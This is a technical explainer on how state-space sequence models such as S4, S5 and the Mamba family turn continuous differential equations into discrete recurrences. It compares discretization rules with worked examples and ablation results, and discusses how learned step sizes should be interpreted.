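# Discretization and step sizes in state-space sequence models: interpreting S4 and Mamba by their continuous parameters or their discrete recurrence

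## From a differential equation to a sequence model

A state-space model (SSM) is a neural-network layer for sequences such as text, audio, sensor readings or DNA. It processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a fixed-size list of numbers called the hidden state. At each position, it updates the state linearly from the previous state and the current input, then computes an output from the new state. Because the state has a fixed size, an SSM's memory use stays constant as the sequence grows. A Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, needs more memory for longer text because it keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of one). Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Mamba-3* that large language models built partly from SSMs and related layers match pure Transformers and are much more efficient.

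Designers write SSMs as differential equations, which describe change in continuous time. This is odd for a component of a language model, because no time passes between one word of a text and the next. A formula then turns the equation into the step-by-step update that the computer runs, so an explanation of what a trained layer does can start from either the equation or the update.

### The equation and its time constants

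The equation has two lines:

h'(t) = A h(t) + B x(t)

y(t) = C h(t)

Here x is the input, h the hidden state, h' its rate of change and y the output. The matrix A governs how the state changes when left alone, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads it out. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, built the model S4 on this equation. (They write x for the state and u for the input; the letters here are those of the later Mamba papers.)

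If the state is a single number, A = -1 and there is no input, the equation becomes h' = -h, with solution h(t) = e^(-t) h(0). After one unit of time, 37 percent of the starting value remains; after two units, 14 percent; after three, 5 percent. The time constant, the time the state takes to shrink to 1/e of its value, is one divided by the decay rate. Here the decay rate is 1, so the time constant is also 1. With A = -0.01, the time constant would be 100.

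When the state has many numbers, the eigenvalues of A play the role of that single -1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the state along a particular direction. In coordinates that follow those directions, the matrix is diagonal and the system separates into one-number equations, each with its own eigenvalue. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* that almost every SSM has such a form. Their model S4D is a collection of one-dimensional systems from the start.

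Eigenvalues can be complex numbers. One scheme for S4D, which *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) describes, starts training from the values -1/2 + iπn. For n = 1 the state evolves as

e^(At) = e^(-t/2) (cos πt + i sin πt).

This state spirals toward zero. It decays with a time constant of 2 and makes half a turn per unit of time, so a state that starts at 1 is -0.61 after one unit and +0.37 after two. The real part of the eigenvalue sets the decay rate, and the imaginary part sets the oscillation frequency. In a system that maps real inputs to real outputs, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and the imaginary parts cancel in the output. If the real part were positive, the state would grow without limit, so S4D normally passes the real part through a function that keeps it negative.

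### From the equation to a step

A computer receives the input at separate positions, x_1, x_2 and so on, so the layer needs a step size Δ, a positive number that fixes how long the equation runs for each of them. Suppose the input stays constant at x_t for the whole step. Because the equation is linear, the state at the end of the step is the sum of two parts: what remains of the old state, and what the input has built up in the meantime. That gives

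h_t = Ā h_(t-1) + B̄ x_t

with Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = (ΔA)^(-1) (exp(ΔA) - I) ΔB, where I is the identity matrix.

This update is the discrete recurrence. A, B and Δ are the continuous parameters, and a discretization rule is a formula that turns them into Ā and B̄. The rule above is the zero-order hold (ZOH). *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024), an overview from control theory, lists it as "exact discretization". Other assumptions about the input during a step lead to other rules, and the models below do not all use the same rule.

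With A = -1, B = 1 and Δ = 0.1, the zero-order hold gives Ā = 0.905 and B̄ = 0.095. The input is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the state starts at zero.

| Step | Input x_t | Kept: 0.905 × h_(t-1) | Added: 0.095 × x_t | New state h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.095 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.148 | 0 | 0.148 |

Solving the differential equation directly gives the same values. An input of 1 that lasts 0.2 units of time brings the state to 1 - e^(-0.2) = 0.181, and another 0.2 units without input shrink it to 0.148. The agreement is exact because the input was constant within each step. The time constant of 1 corresponds to ten steps, since 0.905^10 ≈ 0.37. The product ΔA, here -0.1, is the log-decay per step, and its exponential is the fraction of the state that remains after each step.

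These values are close to those used at the start of training in practice. For the real-valued version of the model, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) sets the initial entries of A to -1, -2, -3 and so on, and the starting level of the step size between 0.001 and 0.1.

### Recurrence, convolution and selection

Writing the recurrence out step by step turns it into a weighted sum over past inputs:

y_t = C B̄ x_t + C Ā B̄ x_(t-1) + C Ā² B̄ x_(t-2) + …

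The weights C B̄, C Ā B̄, C Ā² B̄, … form a kernel, and sliding this kernel along the input is a convolution. In the example, with C = 1, the kernel begins 0.095, 0.086, 0.078, 0.070. The fourth output is 0.070 × 1 + 0.078 × 1 + 0 + 0 = 0.148, as before. *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) presented the differential equation, the recurrence and the convolution as three views of one layer. The recurrence suits text generation, where inputs arrive one by one and each takes a fixed amount of computation. For training, the convolution works well because the whole sequence is available and a fast Fourier transform can process all positions together.

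A parallel scan can also compute the recurrence, handling many steps at once. Two successive steps combine into a single step of the same form, with decay Ā_2 Ā_1 and input Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2. The scan merges neighboring steps in pairs, then merges the pairs, and continues this way, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, based their model S5 on this scan.

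The convolution works only if the same kernel applies everywhere, which requires Ā and B̄ to be the same at every position. Such a model is called time-invariant. It can weight inputs by how long ago they came, but it cannot retain one token and discard another based on their content. Gu and Dao tested this limitation with a task called Selective Copying, in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random distances among filler. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3 percent accuracy, while the same network with selective layers instead reached 97.0 percent.

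In a selective model, the layer computes Δ, B and C from each token. The decay exp(Δ_t A) therefore varies along the sequence with the step size Δ_t, even though A is fixed. If A = -1, a token with Δ_t = 0.001 preserves 99.9 percent of the previous state and a token with Δ_t = 3 preserves 5 percent, which is why many researchers describe Δ_t as a gate. No single convolution kernel describes such a layer, so Mamba uses a scan instead of a convolution.

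A varying step size does not by itself make a model selective. S5 can process measurements taken at irregular intervals by matching each step to the recorded time gap, regardless of the values measured. *TIDES* (Soydan, Bessa and colleagues, 2026) contrasts S5, whose step represents physical time, with Mamba, whose step is a learned function of the input and does not use physical time.

### A short line of descent

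*Legendre Memory Units* (Voelker, Kajić and Eliasmith, 2019) introduced the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU), a memory cell whose state summarizes a sliding window of the past. Its A is derived mathematically, and each layer can adapt its time step during training. In practice users often change neither, and Ā and B̄ usually stay frozen, as *Parallelizing Legendre Memory Unit Training* (2021) notes. In *HiPPO*, Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020) generalized the derivation. They choose a measure, which weights past moments by importance, and derive the A whose state best summarizes the past under that weighting. The user sets Δ, except in the LegS variant, whose recurrence has no timescale.

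The Linear State-Space Layer (LSSL), the subject of the three-views paper, took its A from a family of such structured matrices and gave each input feature its own Δ. Training A and Δ was possible in principle but required very heavy computation, most of which S4 removed. S4 starts A at a HiPPO matrix, stored as a well-behaved (normal) part plus a low-rank correction, and learns one Δ per channel (an input dimension with its own small state). The starting matrix mattered a great deal in this period. Gu and colleagues report in the S4 paper that starting from a HiPPO matrix instead of a random one raised accuracy from 60 to 98 percent on classifying handwritten digits pixel by pixel.

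S4D dropped the low-rank correction and kept a diagonal, complex A. As in S4, Δ is learned and does not depend on the input. S4D performed about as well as S4. S5 also has a diagonal, complex A, but a single system processes all channels together, and each state component has its own learned Δ.

Mamba switched to a real diagonal A by default and computed Δ from the token. Gu and Dao suspect that complex values help with continuous signals such as audio but do little for text. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) introduced Mamba-2, which reduced A to a single number per head, giving up some flexibility for speed. A head is a group of channels, typically 64 or 128, that share one Δ_t and one decay. Mamba-3 brought complex values back as rotations of the state and computed both A and Δ from the token. Lahoti and colleagues found that a constant A performed about equally well, and they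 made it token-dependent mainly for consistency.

### Two ways to describe one layer

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network's outputs by the computation inside it. Researchers look for the internal values that carry a given piece of information and test their explanations by changing those values. In patching, for example, they replace an internal value in one run with the value from another run and see how the output changes. They often study the induction task, in which a model that has seen "Harry Potter" once in a text should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". Gu and Dao trained a two-layer Mamba on a miniature version of this task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it solved the task perfectly at 1,048,576 tokens. They credit the selective layer, which can retain the relevant token and ignore everything in between. A mechanistic account would also have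 to identify the state components that hold the token and the quantities that keep them from decaying over a million steps, which might be values of Δ_t close to 0 or, equally, values of Ā_t close to 1.

Should an explanation of a trained model use the continuous parameters A, B and Δ, or the discrete parameters Ā and B̄? For example, one state component of a Mamba layer might have A = -1, and the layer might compute Δ_t = 3 when the input token is a full stop.

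- In continuous terms: this component has a time constant of 1, and the system runs for 3 units of time on the full stop.
- In discrete terms: at the full stop, the layer multiplies this component by 0.05.

Gu and Dao give both the discrete and the continuous interpretation of Δ in a single paragraph. They write that a large Δ mechanically resets the state and focuses on the current input, and that the layer, seen as a continuous system, attends to that input for longer.

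Both claims fit the numbers, but the continuous one is more specific. It assigns the layer a rate and a duration, whereas the factor of 0.05 depends only on their product, so A = -3 with Δ_t = 1 would produce it too. The continuous claim also gives the correct input weight only with the right discretization rule. Under the zero-order hold, the full stop would enter the state with a weight of 0.95 times B_t. The released code of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses a simpler rule, as Lahoti and colleagues document, which gives a weight of 3 times B_t.

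The designers of these models have favored both descriptions. Dao and Gu leave the continuous parameters out of their notation for Mamba-2 and work with the discrete ones, "which govern the main SSM recurrence". The Mamba paper had already noted that discretization is mechanically just the first step of the computation, and that a model can skip it and learn Ā and B̄ directly. Lahoti and colleagues, by contrast, derived Mamba-3's new recurrence from the differential equation and argue that other views of these layers would not have led to it so readily. That is a good reason to use the equation when designing a model, but weaker evidence about what a trained network computes. A continuous description can also mislead if it reports A alone, because the eigenvalues of the discretized system depend heavily on the learned Δ, as *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* stresses.

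The continuous description is useful because it leads to predictions that the recurrence alone does not. If Δ is a real duration, then doubling it has the same effect as letting the system run for twice as long, and sampling a signal twice as densely calls for half the step. In the worked example, Ā would go from 0.905 to 0.951, and two new steps would multiply the state by the same factor as one old step. The recurrence alone gives no reason to replace 0.905 with that particular value. Whether these predictions hold for trained networks has to be tested, and the answer may differ between S4, whose Δ is constant along the sequence, and Mamba, whose Δ_t is computed from the token.

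## The rules that turn the equation into a recurrence

Over one step of length Δ, the state changes by the integral of its rate of change:

h_t = h_(t-1) + ∫₀^Δ (A h(τ) + B x(τ)) dτ

Here τ runs from the start of the step to its end. The integral contains two unknowns, the state h(τ) and the input x(τ), which the model has only at the positions of the tokens. A discretization rule is a set of assumptions about how both behave during the step.

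### Four approximations of one integral

Forward Euler freezes the state at its old value. The rate of change is then A h_(t-1) + B x_t throughout the step, and multiplying it by Δ gives

h_t = (I + ΔA) h_(t-1) + ΔB x_t.

A numerical analyst would also take the input from the start of the step, x_(t-1). Sequence models use the current token instead, so the output at each position can depend on the token there.

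Backward Euler freezes the state at its new value, which then appears on both sides: h_t = h_(t-1) + Δ(A h_t + B x_t). Solving for h_t gives

h_t = (I - ΔA)^(-1) h_(t-1) + (I - ΔA)^(-1) ΔB x_t.

The bilinear rule takes the average of the old and the new state, as the trapezoidal rule does for the area under a curve. This leads to (I - ΔA/2) h_t = (I + ΔA/2) h_(t-1) + ΔB x_t, and so to

h_t = (I - ΔA/2)^(-1) (I + ΔA/2) h_(t-1) + (I - ΔA/2)^(-1) ΔB x_t.

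A strict trapezoidal rule would average the input as well, over x_(t-1) and x_t. The version in S4 uses x_t alone.

The zero-order hold needs no assumption about the state. Multiplying the differential equation by e^(-Aτ) merges the two terms that contain h into one derivative, d/dτ (e^(-Aτ) h) = e^(-Aτ) B x. Integrating this over the step and multiplying by e^(ΔA) gives

h_t = e^(ΔA) h_(t-1) + ∫₀^Δ e^((Δ-τ)A) B x(τ) dτ.

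Everything up to this point is exact. The integral contains an exponential because input that arrives at time τ decays for the remaining time Δ - τ. The rule now assumes that x(τ) equals x_t for the whole step. The integral of the exponential is A^(-1) (e^(ΔA) - I), and multiplying it by B gives the B̄ of the first section.

When A is diagonal, these formulas apply to each state component separately, with scalars in place of matrices. In the table, z = ΔA is the log-decay per step. The last three columns each give Ā, then B̄, for A = -1 and B = 1.

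| Rule | Ā | B̄ | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 1 + z | ΔB | 0.900, 0.100 | 0, 1 | -3, 4 |
| Backward Euler | 1/(1 - z) | ΔB/(1 - z) | 0.909, 0.091 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| Bilinear | (1 + z/2)/(1 - z/2) | ΔB/(1 - z/2) | 0.905, 0.095 | 0.333, 0.667 | -0.333, 1.333 |
| Zero-order hold | e^z | ΔB (e^z - 1)/z | 0.905, 0.095 | 0.368, 0.632 | 0.018, 0.982 |

At Δ = 0.1 the four rules nearly agree. The exact decay factor is e^z = 1 + z + z²/2 + z³/6 + …. Forward Euler keeps only 1 + z, and backward Euler has z² in place of z²/2. The bilinear rule matches the series until the cubic term, where it has z³/4 instead of z³/6. The exact time constant is 10 steps; forward Euler gives 9.5, backward Euler 10.5 and the bilinear rule 9.99. At Δ = 4 the four rules give very different decay factors.

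One property survives even there. In every cell Ā and B̄ add up to 1, so under a constant input of 1 each update has its resting point at a state of 1, as the differential equation does. (Forward Euler at Δ = 4 has the resting point but never settles on it, because every step triples the distance.)

### Where each rule sends an eigenvalue

The differential equation is stable if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The recurrence is stable if every eigenvalue of Ā has an absolute value below 1. A rule maps each eigenvalue of A to an eigenvalue of Ā, and it can turn a stable equation into an unstable recurrence.

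Forward Euler can easily make a stable system unstable. It maps a to 1 + Δa, which for real a stays inside the unit circle only while Δa is above -2. The limit on Δ is much tighter for oscillating components. For the S4D starting values a = -1/2 + iπn, the condition is Δ < 1/(1/4 + π²n²), which allows a step of 0.099 for n = 1 but only 0.001 for n = 10, the bottom of the range for Mamba's initial step sizes. Backward Euler is stable for every Δ, but it damps oscillations that should persist. A component that should turn by one radian per step without decay would lose 29 percent of its size at each step. Lahoti and colleagues' overview of discretization rules lists no published SSM that uses either Euler rule.

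The zero-order hold sets Ā = e^(Δa), so each component decays and rotates exactly as it does in the continuous equation. If a is real, Ā is always positive.

The bilinear rule maps the stable half of the complex plane exactly onto the inside of the unit circle, so a stable equation gives a stable recurrence at any step size. However, the rule also warps frequencies, so a component that should turn by an angle of ωΔ per step turns by 2 arctan(ωΔ/2) instead. The difference is negligible for small angles (0.312 radians instead of 0.314 for n = 1 and Δ = 0.1). For n = 10 at the same step size, the component should turn 180 degrees per step but turns 115 degrees.

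The bilinear rule also distorts decay, which matters when estimating memory lengths from a trained S4. Under the continuous equation, that same component should keep 95.1 percent of its size per step, a time constant of 20 steps. Putting z = -0.05 + 3.14i into the bilinear formula gives an Ā with absolute value 0.986, a time constant of about 69 steps. The real part of A is then a poor guide to the layer's memory length, although it alone sets the decay rate in the continuous equation.

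For a real eigenvalue, the bilinear rule makes Ā negative once ΔA falls below -2. At ΔA = -4, Ā is (1 - 2)/(1 + 2) = -1/3, so the state shrinks to a third and flips its sign at every step. At ΔA = -40, Ā is -0.905, which has the same absolute value as Ā at ΔA = -0.1. A component that the continuous equation almost eliminates within one step therefore lasts about ten steps in the recurrence, alternating in sign. In S4, a larger decay rate means faster forgetting down to ΔA = -2 and slower forgetting below it. The sign flips are useful for tasks such as parity, deciding whether a text contains an odd number of 1s, which need a state that can change sign.

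S4-type models usually start far from these values. With the real part of A at -1/2 and a step size of at most 0.1, the real part of ΔA is at least -0.05. But the large angles occur from the start, so the warping of oscillations is the more practical concern.

### What Mamba runs

Gu and Dao give the zero-order hold as Mamba's rule. The released code keeps the exact decay and simplifies the input weight:

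h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t

Readers of the code knew this early on. In *MambaByte*, Wang, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) trained Mamba on raw bytes instead of tokens. Their appendix sets out the zero-order hold, but a footnote adds that Mamba discretizes B with a simplified Euler rule. They justify this empirically, without giving numbers, saying that A had turned out to matter more than B and that the simplification did not change performance significantly. *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes the update as a mix of the zero-order hold and the Euler method. This is correct, since Ā comes from the last row of the table above and B̄ from the first.

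The mix is a good approximation when steps are short. The zero-order hold multiplies ΔB by (e^z - 1)/z = 1 + z/2 + …, and Mamba's code replaces this factor with 1. At z = -0.1, the code's input weight is 5 percent larger than the zero-order-hold weight. At z = -3, the case of the full stop in the first section, it is more than three times as large. The error also varies among the components of a channel. MambaByte's layers have 16 components per channel, and if these start at A = -1 to -16, a token with Δ_t = 0.1 enters the slowest component with 1.05 times the zero-order-hold weight and the fastest with twice that weight.

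The resting point also moves. With A = -1 and a constant input of 1, the state now settles at Δ/(1 - e^(-Δ)), which is 1.05 for Δ = 0.1, 1.58 for Δ = 1 and 4.07 for Δ = 4. Ā and B̄ no longer sum to 1, so Δ_t can no longer be read simply as a gate that trades old state against new input.

A researcher who takes A, B_t and Δ_t from a trained Mamba and rebuilds the states with the paper's formula will therefore get the wrong states. The errors will be largest at the tokens with the largest steps, which are often the tokens of interest. The discrete recurrence that the code runs does not have this ambiguity.

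For two generations of models the simplified rule had no derivation. The textbook formulas assume that A, B and Δ stay the same forever, whereas in Mamba they (or at least B and Δ) change with every token. Lahoti and colleagues supplied a derivation for time-varying systems in 2026. They start from the exact solution, which has the same form as above except that the decay between two moments is now the exponential of an integral:

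h_t = exp(∫ A(s) ds) h_(t-1) + ∫ exp(∫_τ A(s) ds) B(τ) x(τ) dτ

The outer integral and the first inner one run over the step; the second inner one runs from τ to the end of the step. The first approximation holds A(s) at its value at the end of the step, A_t. This turns the decay into exp(Δ_t A_t) and leaves one integral over the input:

∫ e^((end-τ)A_t) B(τ) x(τ) dτ

The recurrence depends on how we approximate the remaining integral. If we hold B and x at their end-of-step values and integrate the exponential exactly, we get the zero-order hold with A_t, B_t and Δ_t in place of constants. Mamba's paper made that substitution without proof, and this derivation justifies it. If we instead hold the whole integrand, including the exponential, at its end-of-step value, we get the rule used in Mamba's code. No time remains for decay at the end of the step, so the exponential is 1 and the integral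 becomes Δ_t B_t x_t. Lahoti and colleagues call this the exponential-Euler rule.

The rule in the code is a valid first-order method, but it is less accurate than the zero-order hold when the input is constant during a step. The derivation came after the code and shows only that the recurrence is consistent with a differential equation.

### The exponential-trapezoidal rule

The same remaining integral leads to Mamba-3's rule. In place of the integrand's value at the end of the step, take a weighted average of the values at both ends. At the end the integrand is B_t x_t. At the start it is exp(Δ_t A_t) B_(t-1) x_(t-1), because input from the start of the step has the whole step in which to decay. With weight λ_t on the end and 1 - λ_t on the start, the recurrence is

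h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + β_t B_(t-1) x_(t-1) + γ_t B_t x_t

where α_t = exp(Δ_t A_t), β_t = (1 - λ_t) Δ_t α_t and γ_t = λ_t Δ_t. The layer computes λ_t from the current token and squeezes it between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. Setting λ_t = 1 recovers the exponential-Euler rule, and λ_t = 1/2 the classical trapezoidal rule, now applied only to the input. (The bilinear rule of S4 applies it to the state. Despite the shared name, Mamba-3's Ā never has S4's warping or its negative values.)

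For A = -1, Δ = 0.1 and a steady input of 1, the exact contribution of one step is 0.0952. The exponential-Euler rule gives 0.1000. The trapezoidal weights of one half give 0.05 × 0.905 + 0.05 = 0.0952, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

The formula can also be interpreted without continuous time. Let v_t = B_t x_t be the token's input to the state. The layer first mixes neighboring inputs, u_t = γ_t v_t + β_t v_(t-1), and then runs the ordinary recurrence h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + u_t. The first operation is a convolution of width two whose weights depend on the token. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also contain a short convolution (four positions wide in MambaByte), but it acts on x, and often on B and C, before they reach the recurrence, whereas Mamba-3 mixes the products of B and x inside the recurrence.

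Unrolling the recurrence shows the effect of the extra term when α, Δ and λ are the same at every position. A single input of 1 contributes λΔ to the state when it arrives, then αΔ, α²Δ and so on at later positions. Under the exponential-Euler rule, the contributions are Δ, αΔ, α²Δ and so on, so the two kernels differ only in their first entry. In a time-invariant model, the trapezoidal rule would therefore only reduce the weight of the current token relative to the past.

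In Mamba-3 the parameters do vary, and the entry for the following position is α_(t+1) (λ_t Δ_t + (1 - λ_(t+1)) Δ_(t+1)). Part of a token's weight in the state now depends on the next token's step size and λ. The next token can therefore strengthen the contribution of its immediate predecessor in particular, whereas under the exponential-Euler rule it can only shrink that contribution along with everything else in the state. This adds to what one layer can compute, and it is easier to see in the recurrence than in the differential equation.

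To measure how much the rule helps, Lahoti and colleagues trained variants of Mamba-3 with 440 million parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). Besides the rule, they varied the biases, two learned constant vectors that Mamba-3 adds to B and C.

| Variant | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Exponential-Euler, no biases | 16.68 |
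| Exponential-trapezoidal, no biases | 16.49 |
| Exponential-Euler, with biases | 15.81 |
| Trapezoidal with λ fixed at 1/2, with biases | 15.76 |
| Full Mamba-3 (learned λ, with biases) | 15.72 |
| Full Mamba-3 plus the usual short convolution | 15.85 |

The new rule lowers perplexity by 0.19 without the biases and by 0.09 with them. The biases alone lower it by 0.87. On these figures the two changes overlap, since each lowers perplexity less when the other is present, although Lahoti and colleagues write that they "synergize well". Both changes make the layer behave more like a convolution, which would explain the overlap. Lahoti and colleagues suggest this effect for the biases too, since a constant part of B and C gives the layer a component that treats every token alike.

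Small differences in this table are not very reliable. In a separate ablation of the biases, perplexity is 16.52 without them and 15.69 for the full model, each 0.03 away from its value in this table. The 0.04 advantage of a learned λ over a fixed one is barely larger. By comparison, starting the trainable biases at one instead of zero lowers perplexity by 0.85, from 16.57 to 15.72.

Many earlier recurrent models depended on a short convolution, but Mamba-3 does not need one. GoombaLab's *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a blog post by the model's designers, reports that adding it back slightly worsens performance and leaves retrieval from realistic text intact, although small synthetic recall tasks are somewhat harder to learn without it. The designers credit the biases and the trapezoidal rule together with replacing the convolution, but say they did not study the mechanism theoretically. The biases alone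 may be enough, since the table shows that the model with biases and the old exponential-Euler rule reaches 15.81 without a short convolution, slightly better than the full model with one. Testing whether the trapezoidal rule contributes to the replacement would also require a run of the exponential-Euler model with both biases and the convolution, which the ablation does not include.

### Numerical accuracy and model quality

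Mamba-3's rule came out of an effort to approximate the integral better, so it is tempting to conclude that it works because it approximates the integral better. The error formula makes the claim testable. Let g(τ) be the integrand. Lahoti and colleagues show that the weighted average misses the true integral by

(1/2 - λ_t) Δ_t² g' + (1/6 - λ_t/2) Δ_t³ g'' + …

with the derivatives taken at the start of the step. If λ_t is 1/2, or approaches 1/2 at least as fast as Δ_t approaches zero, the first term shrinks to the size of the second, and the rule is second-order accurate. For any other λ_t it is a first-order method like exponential-Euler. Mamba-3 imposes no such condition. Its λ_t can take any value between 0 and 1 at any step size, and its designers report that leaving it free works better than enforcing accuracy.

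That is only weak evidence against the accuracy explanation, because the difference between 15.72 and 15.76 is barely larger than the 0.03 by which repeated results for the same configuration differ. It is safer to say that the guaranteed second-order method shows no advantage over the unconstrained one. The guaranteed method's 0.05 advantage over exponential-Euler is also too small to rely on.

Accuracy may also not be well defined here. The proof assumes that A, B and x are smooth functions of time within each step, with three bounded derivatives, but a text doesn't define any values between two words. Second-order accuracy also applies only to the input integral. The preceding approximation, which holds A at its end-of-step value, has its own error of order Δ_t² whenever A varies, and in Mamba-3 A depends on the token. The complete rule is then first-order even with λ_t = 1/2.

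A weather model approximates an atmosphere that exists independently of it, so a better integrator makes it more accurate. A trained SSM learns A, B and Δ under a particular discretization rule, so training can compensate for the rule's error. For example, with Δ = 0.1 and A = -1, forward Euler gives Ā = 0.900, while the exact solution gives 0.905. If 0.905 works better, training can move A to -0.95. When the step size is constant, one rule can match nearly everything another does with different parameters. The rules still differ in where training starts, how a change in A affects Ā, and the few values of Ā (negative ones, for instance) that only some of them can reach.

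Experience with time-invariant models fits this. S4 uses the bilinear rule, and S4D and S5 use the zero-order hold. Gu, Gupta and colleagues tried both rules in S4D and found that the choice made little difference. Training evidently finds good parameters under either rule, despite the warping described above.

The choice of rule should matter more in a selective model, where the learned parameters are less able to compensate for it. Switching from exponential-Euler to the zero-order hold multiplies the input by (e^z - 1)/z, a factor that then changes with the token and differs between channels and state components. Mamba computes one vector B_t per token for all channels, so B_t cannot cancel the factor everywhere. Wang and colleagues remark, without giving figures, that the simplification left performance roughly unchanged. If they are right, this suggests that this particular difference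 is harmless in language modeling.

Results on images look different. In *Beyond ZOH*, Ibrahim, Liu and Wang (2026) trained Vision Mamba with six rules and otherwise identical settings. Vision Mamba is a selective model that cuts an image into patches and scans them as a sequence in both directions. Two of the rules appeared above. Of the other four, first-order hold assumes that the input changes linearly between samples, while polynomial interpolation and higher-order hold assume smoother curves. The fourth, the Runge-Kutta method (RK4), evaluates the rate of change four times per step and is accurate to fourth order. The table gives classification accuracy in percent for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, and average precision for object detection, with a strict overlap criterion, for COCO.

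| Rule | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hold | 71.12 | 43.84 | 49.6 |
| First-order hold | 71.14 | 43.08 | 49.4 |
| Bilinear | 71.95 | 44.69 | 52.1 |
| Polynomial interpolation | 72.76 | 45.87 | 53.2 |
| Higher-order hold | 72.74 | 46.16 | 54.1 |
| Runge-Kutta 4 | 71.63 | 44.27 | 52.0 |

The pattern is similar on image segmentation, with 41.0 for the zero-order hold, 43.9 for the bilinear rule and 45.4 for polynomial interpolation. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with ten random seeds. The mean gain over the zero-order hold was 1.09 points for the bilinear rule, 2.33 for polynomial interpolation and 2.66 for higher-order hold, all with p < 0.001. They recommend the bilinear rule as the new default because it barely reduces speed, and they attribute the gains to a more faithful treatment of edges and textures.

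The gains look real, at least on CIFAR-100. The attribution to accuracy is much harder to accept, and the ranking already speaks against it: the fourth-order method loses to the second-order one on all three benchmarks in the table, and first-order hold is no better than the zero-order hold. (Its reported seed result is odd, a gain of 0.48 points with p = 0.97. In a one-sided test for improvement, a value that high would normally mean that accuracy fell.)

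A more basic problem is that Ibrahim and colleagues put every rule into the same update, h_(t+1) = Ā h_t + B̄ x_t, which includes only one input sample. A rule that interpolates between two samples needs both, as the exponential-trapezoidal rule does. For A = -1 and Δ = 0.1, a true first-order hold would give the two neighboring inputs weights of about 0.048 and 0.047. The printed formula for B̄ also omits a division by Δ, so it gives its single input a weight of 0.0048. Under a constant input of 1, the state would settle at 0.05 instead of 1.

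The two most successful rules have the same limitation. As printed, each is the zero-order-hold weight plus positive terms on the same input, so neither rule brings in information about neighboring patches. The extra terms only make the input weight rise more steeply with Δ_t, moving it toward the exponential-Euler weight. For polynomial interpolation with A = -1 and B = 1, the weight is 0.098 at Δ = 0.1 and 0.82 at Δ = 1, compared with 0.095 and 0.63 for the zero-order hold and 0.1 and 1 for exponential-Euler. For A = -1, the printed higher-order hold of order one equals exactly Δ, which is the exponential-Euler weight.

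The baseline therefore matters, but it is unclear which rule it used. Ibrahim and colleagues write that the original Mamba kernel supported only the zero-order hold, while Lahoti and colleagues write that it used exponential-Euler. If Lahoti and colleagues are right and the baseline did use a zero-order hold, part of the improvement may come from moving back toward Mamba's original rule. If they are right and the baseline was the unmodified kernel, the first row of the table is mislabeled and the comparison doesn't include a zero-order hold.

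The bilinear and Runge-Kutta rules also alter Ā, so the step size changes how the state decays as well as how strongly the input enters. With the input held constant, Runge-Kutta replaces e^z with its series up to z⁴/24, a polynomial that exceeds 1 once z falls below about -2.8. A long step on a fast component would then amplify the state. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the method's weak results to unstable gradients in its four-stage computation, but an unstable recurrence could also be a cause.

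With selection, the bilinear rule can easily produce negative values of Ā. For a component with A = -16, Ā is negative at any token where Δ_t exceeds 0.125. The model could then keep or flip the sign of that component at each patch, which neither the zero-order hold nor exponential-Euler allows at any setting. It is unknown whether Vision Mamba does this. Training the same model with the bilinear Ā clipped at zero would show how much of the 0.83 points on ImageNet depends on sign flips.

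## Learned step sizes as timescales, and what happens when the sampling rate changes

S4 has one step size per channel, and S5 has one per state component. Gradient descent trains these step sizes along with the other weights. Their initial values are log-uniform between 0.001 and 0.1, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1.

A variety of step sizes seems to help. Smith and colleagues compared an S5 that has a single Δ per layer with one that has a Δ for every state component on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with sequences of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 elements. Separate step sizes raised accuracy on all six, by 3 points on image classification (82.0 to 85.0) and by at most 1.5 points on the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that separate step sizes help because they rescale each eigenvalue independently and because drawing many starting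 values makes an unlucky start less likely.

### How Δ sets the length of memory

In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues introduce Δ as the resolution of the input, meaning that the sample x_k is the value of an underlying signal at time kΔ. This interpretation is hard to apply to data with no underlying signal, and it does not explain the range from 0.001 to 0.1. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from the fact that A, B and Δ enter the standard discretization formulas only through the products ΔA and ΔB. A layer with a step size of 0.01 is therefore the same as one with a step size of 1 whose A and B are a hundred times smaller. Δ then measures how fast the system evolves per sample, whether or not the samples come from a continuous signal.

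Converting this speed into a length requires a system whose memory is known, such as S4's HiPPO starting matrix. Gu and colleagues prove in the same paper that its state summarizes the past under the weighting e^(-t). The mean age under this weighting is one unit of time, or 1/Δ samples. About 63 percent of the weight falls on the last 1/Δ samples and 95 percent on the last 3/Δ. The usual starting range of Δ thus gives mean ages of 10 to 1,000 samples. At 16,000 audio samples per second, that is 0.6 to 62.5 milliseconds.

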